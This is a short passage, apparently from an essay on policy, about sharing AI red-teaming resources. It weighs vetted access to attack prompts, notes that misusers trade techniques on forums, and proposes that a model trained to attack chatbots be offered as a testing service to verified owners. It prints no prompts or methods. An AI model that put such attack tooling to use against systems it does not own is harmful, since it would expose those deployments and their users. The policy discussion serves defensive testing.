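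Vetted access lets specialists check the results without giving the prompts to everyone. But vetting tends to favour people with well-known employers, and a small company may wait weeks for something a criminal can get from a forum. Trim's forum posts, which Mascellino reported, show that people who misuse models have their own ways of sharing. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to evidence that an applicant owns the system under test than to a famous affiliation.

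A model trained to attack other models is the hardest case, because small defenders would benefit greatly from having one but its release would be irreversible. Its developer could instead offer tests as a service. A small shop, for example, would prove that it controls its chatbot, perhaps by adding a code to the chatbot's settings, and receive a list of successful attacks without getting the attacker model. Customers would still have to trust the developer, because a company such as OpenAI would learn the weaknesses of every customer that used the service, including those that build on its competitors' models.
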